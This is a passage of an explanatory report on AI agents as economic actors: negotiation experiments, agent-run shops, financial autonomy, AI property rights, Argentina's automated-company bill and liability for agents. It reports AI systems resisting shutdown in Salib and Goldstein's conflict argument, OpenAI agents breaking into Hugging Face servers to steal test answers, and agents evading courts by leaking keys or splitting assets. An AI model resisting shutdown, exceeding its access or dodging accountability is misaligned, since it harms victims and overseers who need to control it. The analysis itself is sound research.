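People with an Opus agent completed about two more deals on average than people with a Haiku agent. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. One broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. At about 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases per person, the price differences alone come to around $14 on a $100 budget. Under the share claim, there should have been no difference,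 since everyone's agent had the same amount to spend.

The people represented by Haiku, the weaker model, did not seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant that a deal was fair to both parties, people rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance.

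The participants were volunteers from one company trading small items with colleagues, and strangers might bargain harder. Anthropic sells both models, so it has an interest in showing that the better one is worth having. The experiment randomized who got Opus but not which deals took place. If Opus agents were better at spotting promising deals, the price figures may overstate how well they haggled.

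*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments by Zhu and colleagues (2025) as evidence that a company's more capable agent can consistently get better deals from a consumer's weaker one. A company might therefore gain from its agents in every negotiation with customers, even customers richer than itself.

Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect in Anthropic's market. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had started by asking for more. The market had only 69 participants, so Anthropic could easily have missed a modest effect. Anthropic notes some tension between its result and a study by Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), which found that people's prompting strategies do affect how well their agents perform.

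### Assistants as gatekeepers

An assistant that many people rely on to find products has power over sellers, even if it never negotiates. A shop that sells lamps for $10 and earns $2 on each would pay almost $2 per sale to be shown to customers it can't otherwise reach. If the assistant's users buy a million lamps a year, sellers would pay up to $2 million for those sales. The seller's margin limits the fee, so sellers with more market power have more to lose by being left out. Where competition has pushed the price down to cost, the assistant can charge almost nothing.

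The company that runs the assistant would collect the fees, and the user may not know about them. In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) use the term *shadow principals* for developers, advertisers and others whose interests an assistant serves without the user's knowledge. Stocker and Lehr think advertisers may move money from websites to AI developers, because an agent that browses for someone doesn't look at advertisements as a person would.

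Sellers and platforms may be able to exploit shopping agents' biases without an arrangement with the developer. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes research by Affonso (2026) in which platforms and sellers independently learn complementary strategies for exploiting these biases, leaving consumers worse off. But in a theoretical model by Dai and Koh (2024), which Hadfield and Koh discuss, agents' systematic errors can lower market prices enough to leave consumers better off despite the errors.

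Assistants also depend on gatekeepers. Sharp and colleagues list cloud providers, financial institutions and large software platforms, which decide what an agent can connect to. The banks that blocked outside agents in October 2026 used this kind of power.

### Switching to another assistant

The usual reply to worries about gatekeepers is that an assistant that hides good offers should lose its users to one that doesn't. Stocker and Lehr suggest that shopping agents could make it easier to move between platforms. But they also expect assistants that remember their users' preferences to become harder to give up, since a new one would have to learn those preferences again.

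As with entrusted money, users will switch agents only if they notice something is wrong. Anthropic's volunteers saw their results from all four markets side by side and still rated the weaker agent's deals as equally fair. An ordinary shopper sees only the offers one assistant chose, and would have even less reason to switch.

Even when users switch readily, sellers may not benefit. Mark Armstrong (2006), in *Competition in Two-Sided Markets*, describes a *competitive bottleneck*, in which each customer uses one platform and sellers must join every platform to reach everyone. Suppose two assistants have half a million users each. A seller that refuses to pay one assistant loses access to that assistant's half million users, however hard the two compete for users. Competition may force the assistants to spend the sellers' fees on better or cheaper service for users, but sellers still pay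 those fees.

The bottleneck weakens if people consult more than one assistant before they buy. If one assistant hides a seller, the seller can still reach the customer through another, so it has less reason to pay the first. Few people would bother to ask twice about a $10 lamp, but a program could consult several assistants for them at very little cost, if the assistants accept its queries.

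## Whether an agent can pay its own way

Most agents run on someone else's money. Petrol stations, for example, pay for their pricing software, and Anthropic paid for the models that bargained over its employees' belongings. *Financial autonomy* is an agent's ability to cover its running costs from its own income, without a human sponsor. An agent can have this without *operational autonomy*, the ability to act without asking for approval, and vice versa.

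Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, leased a San Francisco shop for $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 to run it, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna chose the stock and decor and hired the staff. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that Luna had lost $62,000 after four months. The shop therefore depends on Andon Labs' money to stay open.

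An agent can pay its own way without being able to accept work by itself. Suppose a translation agent earns $50 a day and costs $10 a day to run, but its owner must approve every job.

Xu (2026) argues in *The Agent Economy* that no current agent has financial autonomy, because a person always holds the legal identity, the bank account or the keys. This standard is stricter than covering one's costs, and the translation agent fails it because its owner could stop the payments at any time. But that owner only has to keep approving the agent's jobs, whereas Andon Labs has to keep paying for Luna.

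### The break-even condition

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe an AI system that would sustain itself without ongoing human participation. It would have to work without real-time oversight, obtain enough resources without a fixed sponsor, survive an attempt by any single party to shut it down, and adapt when conditions change. The requirement about resources comes down to a break-even condition:

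expected income ≥ model use + outside tools + servers + payment fees + failed attempts

Payment fees matter most when an agent sells very cheap services. Xu notes that card processors charge about 30 cents plus a percentage, so an agent would lose more than 60 percent of the price of a 50-cent job to fees. Blockchain payments can cost a fraction of a cent.

Failed attempts can greatly raise the cost of each finished project. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test based on freelance projects, in which the agent Manus succeeded 2.5 percent of the time. If a client pays $200 for a finished project and nothing for a failed one, an agent with that success rate earns an average of $5 per attempt, so it loses money if attempts cost more than that. At a success rate of 50 percent, it could spend up to $100 per attempt. Newer models may well do better than Manus.

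Qu and colleagues also point out that few tests measure income and costs together, so an agent can score well and still lose money on every task. Small mistakes build up over long jobs. An agent that revises its own strategy may also get worse at things it used to do well.

They nevertheless expect self-supporting agents before long, because an agent could survive on one narrow kind of work or run only when it can make a profit. They cite a LinkedIn post about an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also note that the company MiniMax reports a running cost of about $1 an hour for its M2.5 model. At that price, running the blogging agent continuously for a week would cost $168 and leave about $32. This evidence is thin because it rests on one person's account of one week, and the platform that paid for the posts could change its rules.

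### How long $100,000 lasts

An agent that doesn't break even can keep going until its money runs out:

time left = balance ÷ (costs − income)

Costs and income here are monthly amounts. If income is at least as high as costs, the formula doesn't apply, because the balance doesn't shrink on average.

| Agent with $100,000 | Costs minus income, per month | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| Computing at $1 an hour, no income | $730 | 11.4 years |
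| Computing at $1 an hour, income of 50 cents an hour | $365 | 22.8 years |
| Computing at $10 an hour, no income | $7,300 | 14 months |
| A shop that loses money as fast as Luna's | $15,500 | 6.5 months |

The last row may be too pessimistic, because Luna's first four months probably included one-off costs of opening the shop. The first two rows are probably too optimistic for an agent that does complicated work. Andon Labs also has a café in Stockholm, managed by an agent called Mona. According to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026), the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many days the fees for running the model match or exceed the takings. If customers spend $7 each, nine sales bring in $63, so Mona's computing may cost well over the $24 a day that $1 an hour implies.

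An agent with enough savings wouldn't have to work. At 4 percent interest, $219,000 yields $8,760 a year, which pays for computing at $1 an hour around the clock. The interest on $100,000 would cover less than half of that, so the agent would have to draw down its savings, which would last about 15 years instead of the 11 they would last without interest.

### What a wallet adds

Companies that sell cryptocurrency wallets for agents often claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous, because the agent can then earn, spend and "survive" on its own. Allen and colleagues list this among the misconceptions of their field because they think it confuses two meanings of the word. AI researchers call a system autonomous if it acts on what it has perceived and learned, while blockchain developers call a program autonomous if nobody can tamper with it or shut it down. Today's agents are largely autonomous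 in the researchers' sense, but whoever administers the servers can still switch them off.

A wallet changes neither of these things. It lets a program make payments without a person approving each one, which Allen and colleagues call automation. Software connected to an ordinary bank can do the same, although a bank can block a payment more easily than a blockchain can.

An agent may also be unable to spend the money in its wallet, even if it holds the only key. Agents mostly pay in stablecoins, and Allen and colleagues note that two of the main issuers, Circle and Tether, can freeze tokens and do so in response to sanctions requests.

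Qu and colleagues agree that money alone cannot keep an agent running. Even an agent that covers its costs stops if it depends on one hosting account and someone closes that account. They differ from Allen and colleagues mainly in emphasis. Qu and colleagues think agents that no single operator can stop are possible in the near term, while Allen and colleagues stress how much control operators still have.

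Income does affect whether an operator will use that control. Luna has been losing about $15,500 a month, so someone at Andon Labs has to keep deciding that the experiment is worth the money. If Luna made a profit of $15,500 a month instead, it would keep running until someone decided to stop it, and stopping it would cost the company that profit.

This assumes that the operator gets the profit. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements: the agent keeps everything, the agent and its developer share one wallet, or the agent keeps a reserve and pays the developer part of any surplus. They expect arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. If an agent makes a monthly profit of $1,000 and pays its developer 80 percent, it supports itself, but its savings grow by only $200 a month.

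### Project Vend

Anthropic and Andon Labs tested whether an agent could make money running a small office shop in San Francisco. In the first phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month in early 2025 under the name Claudius. Claudius chose the products and set the prices, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Anthropic left the starting balance blank in the published instructions. People from Andon Labs restocked the shelves for an hourly fee and played the wholesaler.

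Claudius lost money. Its largest loss came from selling metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25 percent discount, although they made up nearly all of its customers. After one of them pointed this out, Claudius announced an end to discount codes but offered them again within days.

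Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. The business largely stopped having weeks with a loss, and it expanded to New York and London.

Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but the new agent tripled refunds and doubled store credits, and Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite the new chief executive. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that the changes happened at the same time, so nobody can tell how much each one helped.

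In its second phase, Claudius was close to a real version of the translation agent, because it made a profit but had limited freedom to act. It could not pay suppliers and had to check with a person before each purchase. People also delivered the goods and caught its legal mistakes. One employee stopped it from agreeing to buy onions at a price fixed in advance, which a 1958 US law forbids. Another intervened when it tried to hire a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

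Claudius may not have covered all its costs even then. Anthropic's account of the profits doesn't mention what the models cost to run, and much of the business came from Anthropic's own employees. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal were less friendly customers. They talked an Andon Labs vending machine into giving away its whole stock, and it went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

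### Shops open to the public

Luna's shop sells books, candles and food to the public. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that the founders of Andon Labs helped Luna sign the lease and get permits. The company also employs and pays the workers and steps in when necessary. Luna failed to schedule anyone for the opening day and had to find a worker at the last minute. It later approved every request for time off, even when that left the shop without staff and closed for the day, according to Entrepreneur. The shop was still losing money in September 2026, according to Slashdot.

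The founders told reporters they didn't expect the shop to make much money. They opened it to find out where agents fail, so they had less reason than an ordinary owner to step in and stop the losses. Luna's results show what one agent did when people mostly left it alone. A business that combined an agent with an attentive manager might do much better, but it would also have to pay the manager's salary.

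Mona, the lead agent at a café, runs on Google's Gemini model and started in April 2026 with $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that within about a month, the café had taken in $5,700 and used up more than $16,000 of the budget. Mona arranged the electricity, the internet connection and a permit for outdoor seating. Fortune (2026) reports that it also advertised for a barista, interviewed applicants by phone and made the job offers. But it ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of workers, and canned tomatoes that weren't needed for any dish on the menu.

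An Andon Labs employee said Mona ordered the same things again because old orders no longer fitted in the model's *context window*, the amount of text it can take into account at once. The company hoped the early losses were mostly set-up costs, but the café still wasn't profitable in November.

Agents have done better in simulation. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench, a model runs an imaginary vending machine, and IntuitionLabs reports that some models build up substantial wealth over a simulated year. The public shops have a lease or staff to manage, and customers may not come in, a problem Luna can't fix by keeping better records.

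### Agents that pay for energy

In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) made agents' survival depend on their earnings. Their main experiment had 12 simulated worlds, each with six agents that ran on either GPT or DeepSeek models. Every agent started with 38 units of energy, used 3 units a day plus 0.08 units each time it called its model, and dropped out when its energy reached zero. Solving computer-security puzzles was the only way to create new energy. There were three puzzles each day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units.

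The agents earned 944 units, about a quarter of what they spent. Their 18,349 model calls cost about 1,470 units, and the daily charges came to about 2,370. The average agent spent about 4.9 units a day and earned 1.2. By the formula for how long a balance lasts, 38 units should have kept it going for about 10 days. The agents lasted 11 days on average, but an agent that did nothing would have lasted more than 12.

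Three puzzles a day were worth 70 units, more than enough to cover the roughly 29 units a day it cost to run six agents. But the agents solved only 62 puzzles altogether, earning an average of about 15 units per puzzle, so nearly all the puzzles they solved must have been the easiest kind.

Some agents survived on gifts and loans from others. There were 86 of these transfers, worth 135 units in total. Thirty of the 34 that went to agents unable to afford the next day's charge kept the recipient going past it. Such help can keep one agent going for longer, but it can't sustain a group that spends four times what it earns.

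In half the worlds, the agents elected one agent to hand out the puzzles, and the winners gave themselves a larger share of them than random assignment would have. So an agent's income can depend on who assigns the paid work as well as on its own skill. But Zhang and Shang set the prices and pay, so their experiment can't show whether an agent could break even in a real market.

### Does a small balance keep an agent dependent?

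One argument holds that agents will stay dependent on people because they own so little. There is some mathematics behind it, since an agent that makes a profit on average can still go broke during a run of bad days. Suppose an agent gains $10 on a good day and loses $10 on a bad one, and each day is good with probability p. If p is more than one half,

chance of ever going broke = ((1 − p) ÷ p)^(balance ÷ $10)

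If 55 percent of its days are good, the agent makes $1 a day on average. If it starts with $20, it has a 67 percent chance of eventually going broke. Starting with $100 cuts the chance to 13 percent, and with $1,000 it is practically zero. So of two equally skilled agents, the one that starts with less money is much more likely to need a sponsor to rescue it.

A larger balance protects an agent from bad luck but not from steady losses. At the rate Luna was losing money, another $100,000 would have covered about six more months. Even with the $100,000 it had, Luna depended on people for the lease, the permits and all the physical work.

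An agent that sells only digital work needs much less money. $1,000 pays for about six weeks of computing at $1 an hour, which may be long enough to find customers if the agent is good at something they want. Its skill and access to customers probably matter more than its starting balance.

Qu and colleagues find little evidence that AI agents can support themselves for long in realistic conditions. They count Truth Terminal, the chatbot that promoted the GOAT token, as a partial example. Most projects of that type depend on a single source of income, usually a new joke cryptocurrency, and a platform can cut off that income by changing its rules.

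### Competition between equal agents

Even a skilled agent may not stay profitable if others can do the same work. Suppose a person charges $50 to translate a manual, and the same job costs an agent $2, including fees and failed attempts. The first such agent could charge $45 and keep $43. Once thousands of equally good agents offer the service, each can win customers by undercutting the others, so the price falls towards $2.

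Nobody seems to have measured this among self-supporting agents. The closest work is a warning from Qu and colleagues that agents could push down human freelancers' pay for standardised digital work, because agents work around the clock and cost little to copy. The same pressure would apply to the agents' own pay. Qu and colleagues also expect profit opportunities to fade over time, which is one reason they think a self-supporting agent would have to keep adapting.

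Competition would not hold the price below cost for long, because agents that lost money would go broke and leave the market. The survivors could support themselves but save little. An agent that only breaks even on average, with good and bad days equally likely, is certain to go broke eventually, however large its balance. Enough agents would probably fail for the price to settle slightly above $2, leaving the rest a small margin to cover bad months.

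Cheaper computing would make little difference to this. If the computing cost of a translation fell from $2 to $1, the first agents to benefit would earn more for a while. Once every agent had the cheaper computing, the price of a translation would fall towards $1 and customers would get most of the saving.

The argument holds only if agents are interchangeable and new ones can enter the market. The pricing agents in the simulations kept prices well above cost, but the researchers had fixed the number of sellers. An agent might also have something that others can't copy, such as private data or a long record of good work. A new copy of the same model would have the same skill but no record, so an established agent could charge somewhat more. Xu suggests that agents could also use their reputation as security for loans.

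A shortage of computing could also keep the price of the work high. If there were only enough chips to translate half the manuals that customers wanted at $2, customers would bid the price up, perhaps to $20. Agents that rent their computing would then bid up the rent until most of the extra $18 went to the chips' owners. An agent could keep that money only if it owned chips, so an agent that wanted to become rich would do better to own scarce assets than to rely on its work alone.

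## Whether an AI can own property, and who pays for the harm it does

An AI agent could pay for chips from a wallet to which it held the only key. But if the dealer kept the money and sent nothing, the agent could not sue, because software can't hold the legal title needed to get help from courts and police when somebody else interferes.

### What title adds to control

The most useful addition is probably the enforceable contract. Suppose a customer orders a $5,000 translation, promises to pay on delivery, and then refuses. A human translator can go to court, but an agent can't. The agent could demand payment in advance, but then the customer has to trust the agent. A program on a blockchain can hold the money until both sides have done their part, but it can't easily judge whether the translation is good.

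Legal ownership also makes saving safer. If a thief copies a wallet's key and empties the wallet, a legal owner can ask a court to order the money's return, but an agent can't. Some assets have no key. Land and share registers list owners by name, and an agent that the law doesn't recognise can't register as one.

An owner can also stop other people from interfering with its property. Chips have to sit in somebody's building, and an agent without legal title can't ask a court to stop the building's owner from switching them off or selling them. The agent may spend $100,000 on chips and be able to use them only as long as the building's owner cooperates.

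### Why AI systems have no title today

The law gives property rights to human beings and to organisations, such as companies, that legislatures have chosen to treat as persons. Software is property. Under the default rules, AI systems belong to the companies that create them (Salib and Goldstein, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, 2026). When a shopping agent orders a kettle, the contract is between the shop and the agent's user.

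In 2017 the European Parliament suggested a form of "electronic personhood" for robots, but in 2020 it resolved that AI systems have no legal personality. Some US states have gone further and passed laws against AI personhood. Idaho's 2022 law denies personhood to AI, animals and natural features such as rivers. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred its government bodies from recognising AI as a person in 2024.

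These laws change little for now, since no state had granted an AI personhood. House Bill 469, introduced in Ohio in 2025, would go further by barring AI systems from owning any property, including financial accounts, and from serving as company directors or officers. It will lapse unless the legislature passes it before the session ends in December 2026. Pearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* mentions a handful of states with bills against AI personhood.

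### Owning through a company

A law against AI ownership is easy to get around, because a company can own property and an AI can run a company. If a state forbids AI systems to own anything or to be company officers, three friends can still set up a company, name themselves as its owners and officers, and let an AI system decide how to use the money. The company owns everything, and the friends sign whatever the system asks them to sign. A legal duty to serve the owners' wishes wouldn't prevent this, because the owners want the system to decide.

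The money is still only entrusted to the system, since the friends could change their minds. It would count as the system's own only if no human could claim it. Shawn Bayern, a law professor, argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that US law may already allow this. His argument uses the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible form of company whose owners are called members:

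1. A person sets up an LLC and is its only member.
2. The operating agreement, the contract that governs the company, commits it to do whatever a particular program decides.
3. The person transfers money or other assets to the LLC.
4. The person leaves, and nobody takes their place.

The company would still own its assets and could still sign contracts, but only the program would direct it. Under a model law that many states have copied, however, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern argued that an operating agreement can override this rule. If a court disagreed, the founder could set up two LLCs and make each the only member of the other before leaving. Both would then have a member, although no human would own either.

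Another lawyer, Matthew Scherer, replied in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that courts would be unlikely to accept this. Legislatures wrote these rules for businesses that people own or run, and a judge can interpret a gap in a statute according to its purpose. In practice, an ownerless company might also have to keep its money in cryptocurrency, because a bank that opens an account for a company normally has to identify a person who controls it.

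In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki agreed with Bayern on the law but found the result alarming. States and countries compete for company registration fees, so they have little reason to turn such companies away. A company registered in one permissive place can usually do business in others. No court seems to have ruled on an LLC set up this way.

### Argentina's bill

A legislature could also create such a company deliberately. In June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promoted a bill for "non-human corporations" in the *Financial Times*. He described companies with no human staff, whose robots and AI agents would "exercise independent judgment in unpredictable environments", according to CNA. His government had sent the bill to Congress on 29 May as part of a general reform of company law.

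The bill is more modest than the article. It defines an automated company as one that does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees for its ordinary operation, as quoted in elDiarioAR's *El Gobierno oficializa la reforma societaria*. The company must include "Automated" in its name, according to Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law* (2026). The AI doesn't become a legal person. The company's members are still people or other companies, as Infobae's *Nueva ley de sociedades comerciales* (2026) explains.

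Accounts of the original text differ on who has to be in charge of an automated company. CNA reports that the company would need a human administrator, who could use AI to make decisions but would have to supervise the outcome. iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* reports that researchers at the University of Buenos Aires read the text as allowing a board of AI agents.

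The bill also creates a form of company called a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), which runs on a blockchain and represents its members' stakes with digital tokens. Algorithms could help govern it and distribute its profits. But it would still need a human legal representative, and a human promoter would have unlimited liability for its obligations when it is formed, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*.

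Stanciuc describes human shareholders as optional. But Alejandro Ramírez, who heads the companies inspectorate, told Congress that the bill covers only companies whose members or final beneficiaries are identified, according to El Cronista's *Sociedades con IA*. If he is right, the bill wouldn't create the kind of company Bayern described, because some person could always claim the profits. That person might be hard to trace, since Marval notes that one single-member company could own another.

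If an algorithm causes damage, the company pays from its own assets. In a DAO, the administrator is liable for harm caused by deliberate wrongdoing, abuse of power, or a breach of the law, the bylaws or instructions, according to the legal commentary *Algocracia y DAO*. Federico Sturzenegger, the minister behind the reform, promised DAOs "full legal personality and limited liability", according to El Cronista's *Reforma clave*. So if the administrator has done nothing wrong and the damage exceeds the company's assets, the victims may have to bear the rest. Infobae warns that creditors of some automated companies might find only computer equipment to seize.

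The final law may give people a larger role. A Senate committee resumed debate on 11 August (Ybarra, *Senado*, 2026). Later that month, the government decided to amend the rules on automated companies in response to criticism (El Día, *Reformar las reformas*, 2026). Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party in the Senate, said the new version would require identifiable humans to take responsibility.

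The bill was still in the Senate in early October and is unlikely to move again this year. It isn't among the eleven items the government listed for December's special session (Ámbito, *Presupuesto 2027, Súper RIGI, ley de Soberanía y más*, 2026), and Congress can take up only those items at that session (El Litoral, *Con Presupuesto y reforma electoral en la mira*, 2026). Bills left over from this year wait until 1 March 2027 (Ámbito, *Se acumulan proyectos en el Congreso*).

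### The argument that rights would prevent conflict

Milei's government hopes that its bill will attract investment. Salib and Goldstein want to give AI systems property for a different reason, which is that they think it would make a violent conflict with humans less likely. Their argument is about future systems that outperform people at most valuable work and can carry out long-term plans. It runs roughly as follows:

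1. Developers don't know how to ensure that such a system has exactly the goals they want.
2. The developer owns the system and has good reason to switch it off or retrain it. A system that shares 40 percent of its owner's goals is worth much less than a replacement that shares 80 percent.
3. The system has reason to resist, because it can't achieve its goals once it is off. Its resistance gives people a further reason to shut it down.
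4. If each side can do the other lasting harm, each does better by attacking, whatever the other does.
5. Threats of punishment don't help, because a system that already expects a shutdown has little left to lose. A right not to be switched off doesn't help either, because people can't credibly promise to respect it as systems grow more capable.
6. Trade does help. Every deal leaves both sides better off, and a conflict would put an end to all future deals.
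7. Trade on a large scale requires contracts that courts enforce, property in which to keep the proceeds, and a right to sue anyone who damages it.

A contract not to attack would be useless, since nobody would be left to enforce it after an attack. Salib and Goldstein therefore rely on many ordinary bargains, such as trading computing power for a cancer treatment.

The table uses invented numbers to show how trade could change the incentives. It gives the payoff to one side, and the other side faces the same choice.

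| This side's choice | If the other side stays peaceful | If the other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Stay peaceful, without trade | 3 | 0 |
| Stay peaceful, with trade | 7 | 0 |
| Attack | 5 | 1 |

Without trade, attacking has the higher payoff in both columns. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*, because both sides end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Peace has the higher payoff if the two sides can trade, as long as the other side is peaceful too.

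Attacking is still the better reply to an attack, so trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. If one side thinks the other will stay peaceful with probability q, peace is the better choice only if

7q > 5q + (1 − q)

which means that q must be more than one third. If trade added 10 to the payoff from mutual peace instead of 4, a probability of one ninth would be enough. The more the two sides gain from trade, the less they need to trust each other.

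The argument depends heavily on people having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein reply that people can have a *comparative advantage* even in work that AI does better. Suppose an AI system can produce either $1,000 of research or $50 of bookkeeping in an hour, while a person can produce $20 of bookkeeping. Hiring the person for two and a half hours frees an hour of the system's time for research, so the system could pay the person up to $400 an hour.

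This works only while the system's time is scarce. If it can start another copy of itself for $1 an hour, the same bookkeeping costs it $1, so it would pay a person at most 40 cents an hour to do it. People could still sell land and electricity, but an AI system that won a conflict could take both. Trade in them therefore gives the system less reason to keep the peace than trade in work that only living people can do.

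A more capable system might also gain more from an attack. If the payoff for attacking a peaceful opponent rose from 5 to 8, trade worth 4 would no longer be enough to deter an attack. Letting AI systems accumulate wealth could cause this, because they could spend it on hardware or allies. Salib and Goldstein accept that conflict could still break out in many ways under their proposal.

Their objection to a right not to be switched off, that a legislature can repeal it, also applies in part to property rights. Repealing property rights would hurt people more, because they would lose the AI systems as trading partners. But the legislature could also seize whatever the AI systems had saved, and the temptation to do so would grow with those savings.

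The argument's first step is the most open to doubt. If developers learn to build systems that accept being switched off, the conflict never starts, and the argument does not support letting AI systems own anything. Otherwise, it may be risky to deny AI systems every lawful way to pursue their goals.

Salib and Goldstein also see property as the basis for legal duties. A court could fine an AI system only if the system had money of its own. Whether the threat of a fine would make the system more careful depends on how much it has to lose.

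### The judgment-proof problem

When an agent does damage today, the victim can usually sue a person or company behind it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Pearson points out that OpenAI would be a clear target for a lawsuit because it made the agents and was using them.

Other agents may have nobody behind them whom a court can reach. Pearson calls these agents *untethered*. The owner may be dead, live in a country such as North Korea, or be a shell company with no money. The victim can then recover only what the agent itself has.

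The economist Steven Shavell called this *The Judgment Proof Problem* in a 1986 paper. The threat of liability deters someone only up to the value of the assets that a court can seize. For someone who cares only about money,

value of a precaution = reduction in risk × (damage or seizable assets, whichever is smaller)

Suppose an agent owns $10,000, and each year its work has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 million in damage. A safety check that costs $5,000 a year would cut the chance to 0.1 percent. The check would prevent an average of $90,000 of damage a year, eighteen times its cost. But the agent can't lose more than the $10,000 it owns, so the check would save it an average of only $90 a year, and an agent guided by money alone would skip the check.

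The same problem affects which jobs the agent accepts. Without the check, the work causes an average of $100,000 of damage a year, but the agent's own expected loss is $100. It would therefore do the work for any profit above $100. If the accident happened, the victims would recover 0.1 percent of their losses.

The harm an agent can do depends on everything it commands and on much that it doesn't pay for, but the damages it can pay depend mostly on what it owns. The agent in the first section commanded $1 million but owned only $100,000. Its client's $850,000 could not normally be used to pay the agent's debts unless the client was also responsible for the harm.

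Human owners have long exploited this limit. A New York taxi owner named Carlton divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000. When one of the cabs injured a pedestrian, the state's highest court held in *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966) that splitting the business did not by itself make Carlton personally liable. An agent that can register companies by itself could divide its assets among many more companies, at lower cost.

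### Algorithmic corporations

Before a court can take an agent's money, it has to decide which agent did the damage. Pearson describes an agent as a script that repeatedly calls a language model. A script can call several models, and thousands of scripts can use the same model. If an agent causes an accident and its operator then copies it, changes its instructions and deletes the original, it is unclear whether the agent responsible still exists.

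Arbel, Goldstein and Salib avoid this question in *How to Count AIs* by proposing a registered company for agents, the *algorithmic corporation*. As Pearson describes it, an authority issues the company a digital certificate, signed with the authority's secret key. The certificate contains a public key, and the company holds the matching secret key. To act for the company, an agent presents the certificate and signs with the company's secret key. Anyone can check both signatures, and a court can then hold the company liable no matter how many copies of the agent are running.

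The company also holds the resources its agents need, so agents with a goal of continuing to work have a reason to protect it. CNA reports that Arbel thinks Argentina's bill would benefit from a similar digital identity for agents.

However, the company bears the penalty, while the decision comes from some combination of model, code and instructions. In an ordinary company, managers and shareholders can lose money or go to prison, which gives them a reason to prevent wrongdoing. Pearson doubts that the law would find anything comparable to punish in a company with no people. The proposal assumes an identifiable human owner of record, which an untethered agent lacks.

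An agent could also avoid or reduce the penalty. It might not use its key when it does something illegal, or it might leak the key so that a signature no longer shows who signed. It might also split its assets among many companies. If it held $1 million in a hundred companies of $10,000 each, a judgment that emptied one of them would cost it 1 percent of its wealth.

### Requiring agents to hold capital

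One response to the judgment-proof problem is to require agents to own enough to pay for the harm they might do. After the 2008 financial crisis, US regulators made banks hold more capital so that shareholders would bear more of the losses from bad bets. In the example, the safety check becomes worth its price to the agent once its seizable assets reach

$5,000 ÷ 0.009 = about $556,000

That is far less than the $10 million of possible damage. A requirement can therefore be large enough to make an agent take a cheap and effective precaution but too small to compensate the victims. A more expensive precaution would require more capital. If the check cost $50,000, which would still be well worth it for society, the agent would need about $5.6 million.

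The requirement can work only if the agent keeps the same legal identity between the accident and the judgment. If a new identity costs $1,000, an agent with most of its money elsewhere will abandon the old one rather than pay $556,000. Posting the capital in advance would solve this, because the agent would forfeit it by leaving. But a new agent would then need $556,000 before it could register, and as Pearson notes, it would have to earn that money outside the legal system or borrow it.

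A loan might be a reasonable solution, because a lender who stands to lose $556,000 has a strong reason to find out whether the agent runs its safety checks. The agent would risk little of its own money, so the deterrent would come mainly from the lender.

Courts must also be able to reach the assets, which is easy with a bank account and much harder with cryptocurrency. Pearson suggests restricting what agents can buy, above all computing, most of which comes from companies that obey the law. If those companies had to refuse unregistered agents, money hidden from the courts would be less useful to them. Shruti Rajagopalan, an economist whom Pearson quotes, compares an unregistered agent to a ship without a flag, which the authorities may presume to be unlawful. But some suppliers would ignore the rule, and an agent could pay a person to open an account or buy hardware for it.

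Insurance would require less of a new agent. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, a policy for the full $10 million would cost $100,000 a year without the safety check and $10,000 with it. An insurer that could verify the check would offer a $90,000 discount for a $5,000 precaution. The agent would have to earn at least $15,000 a year to pay for the policy and the check. If it couldn't, its work would probably be worth less than the risk it created.

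The discount depends on the insurer knowing how risky the agent is. Drivers with a history of accidents pay more, and they can't easily change their identity. An agent that could register under a new name after a claim would escape its bad record, and careful agents would pay higher premiums to cover the difference.

A very high requirement may drive agents to countries with lower ones. It would also protect existing firms from competition. If every agent that sold translations needed $10 million, few could enter the market, and those that did could charge more.

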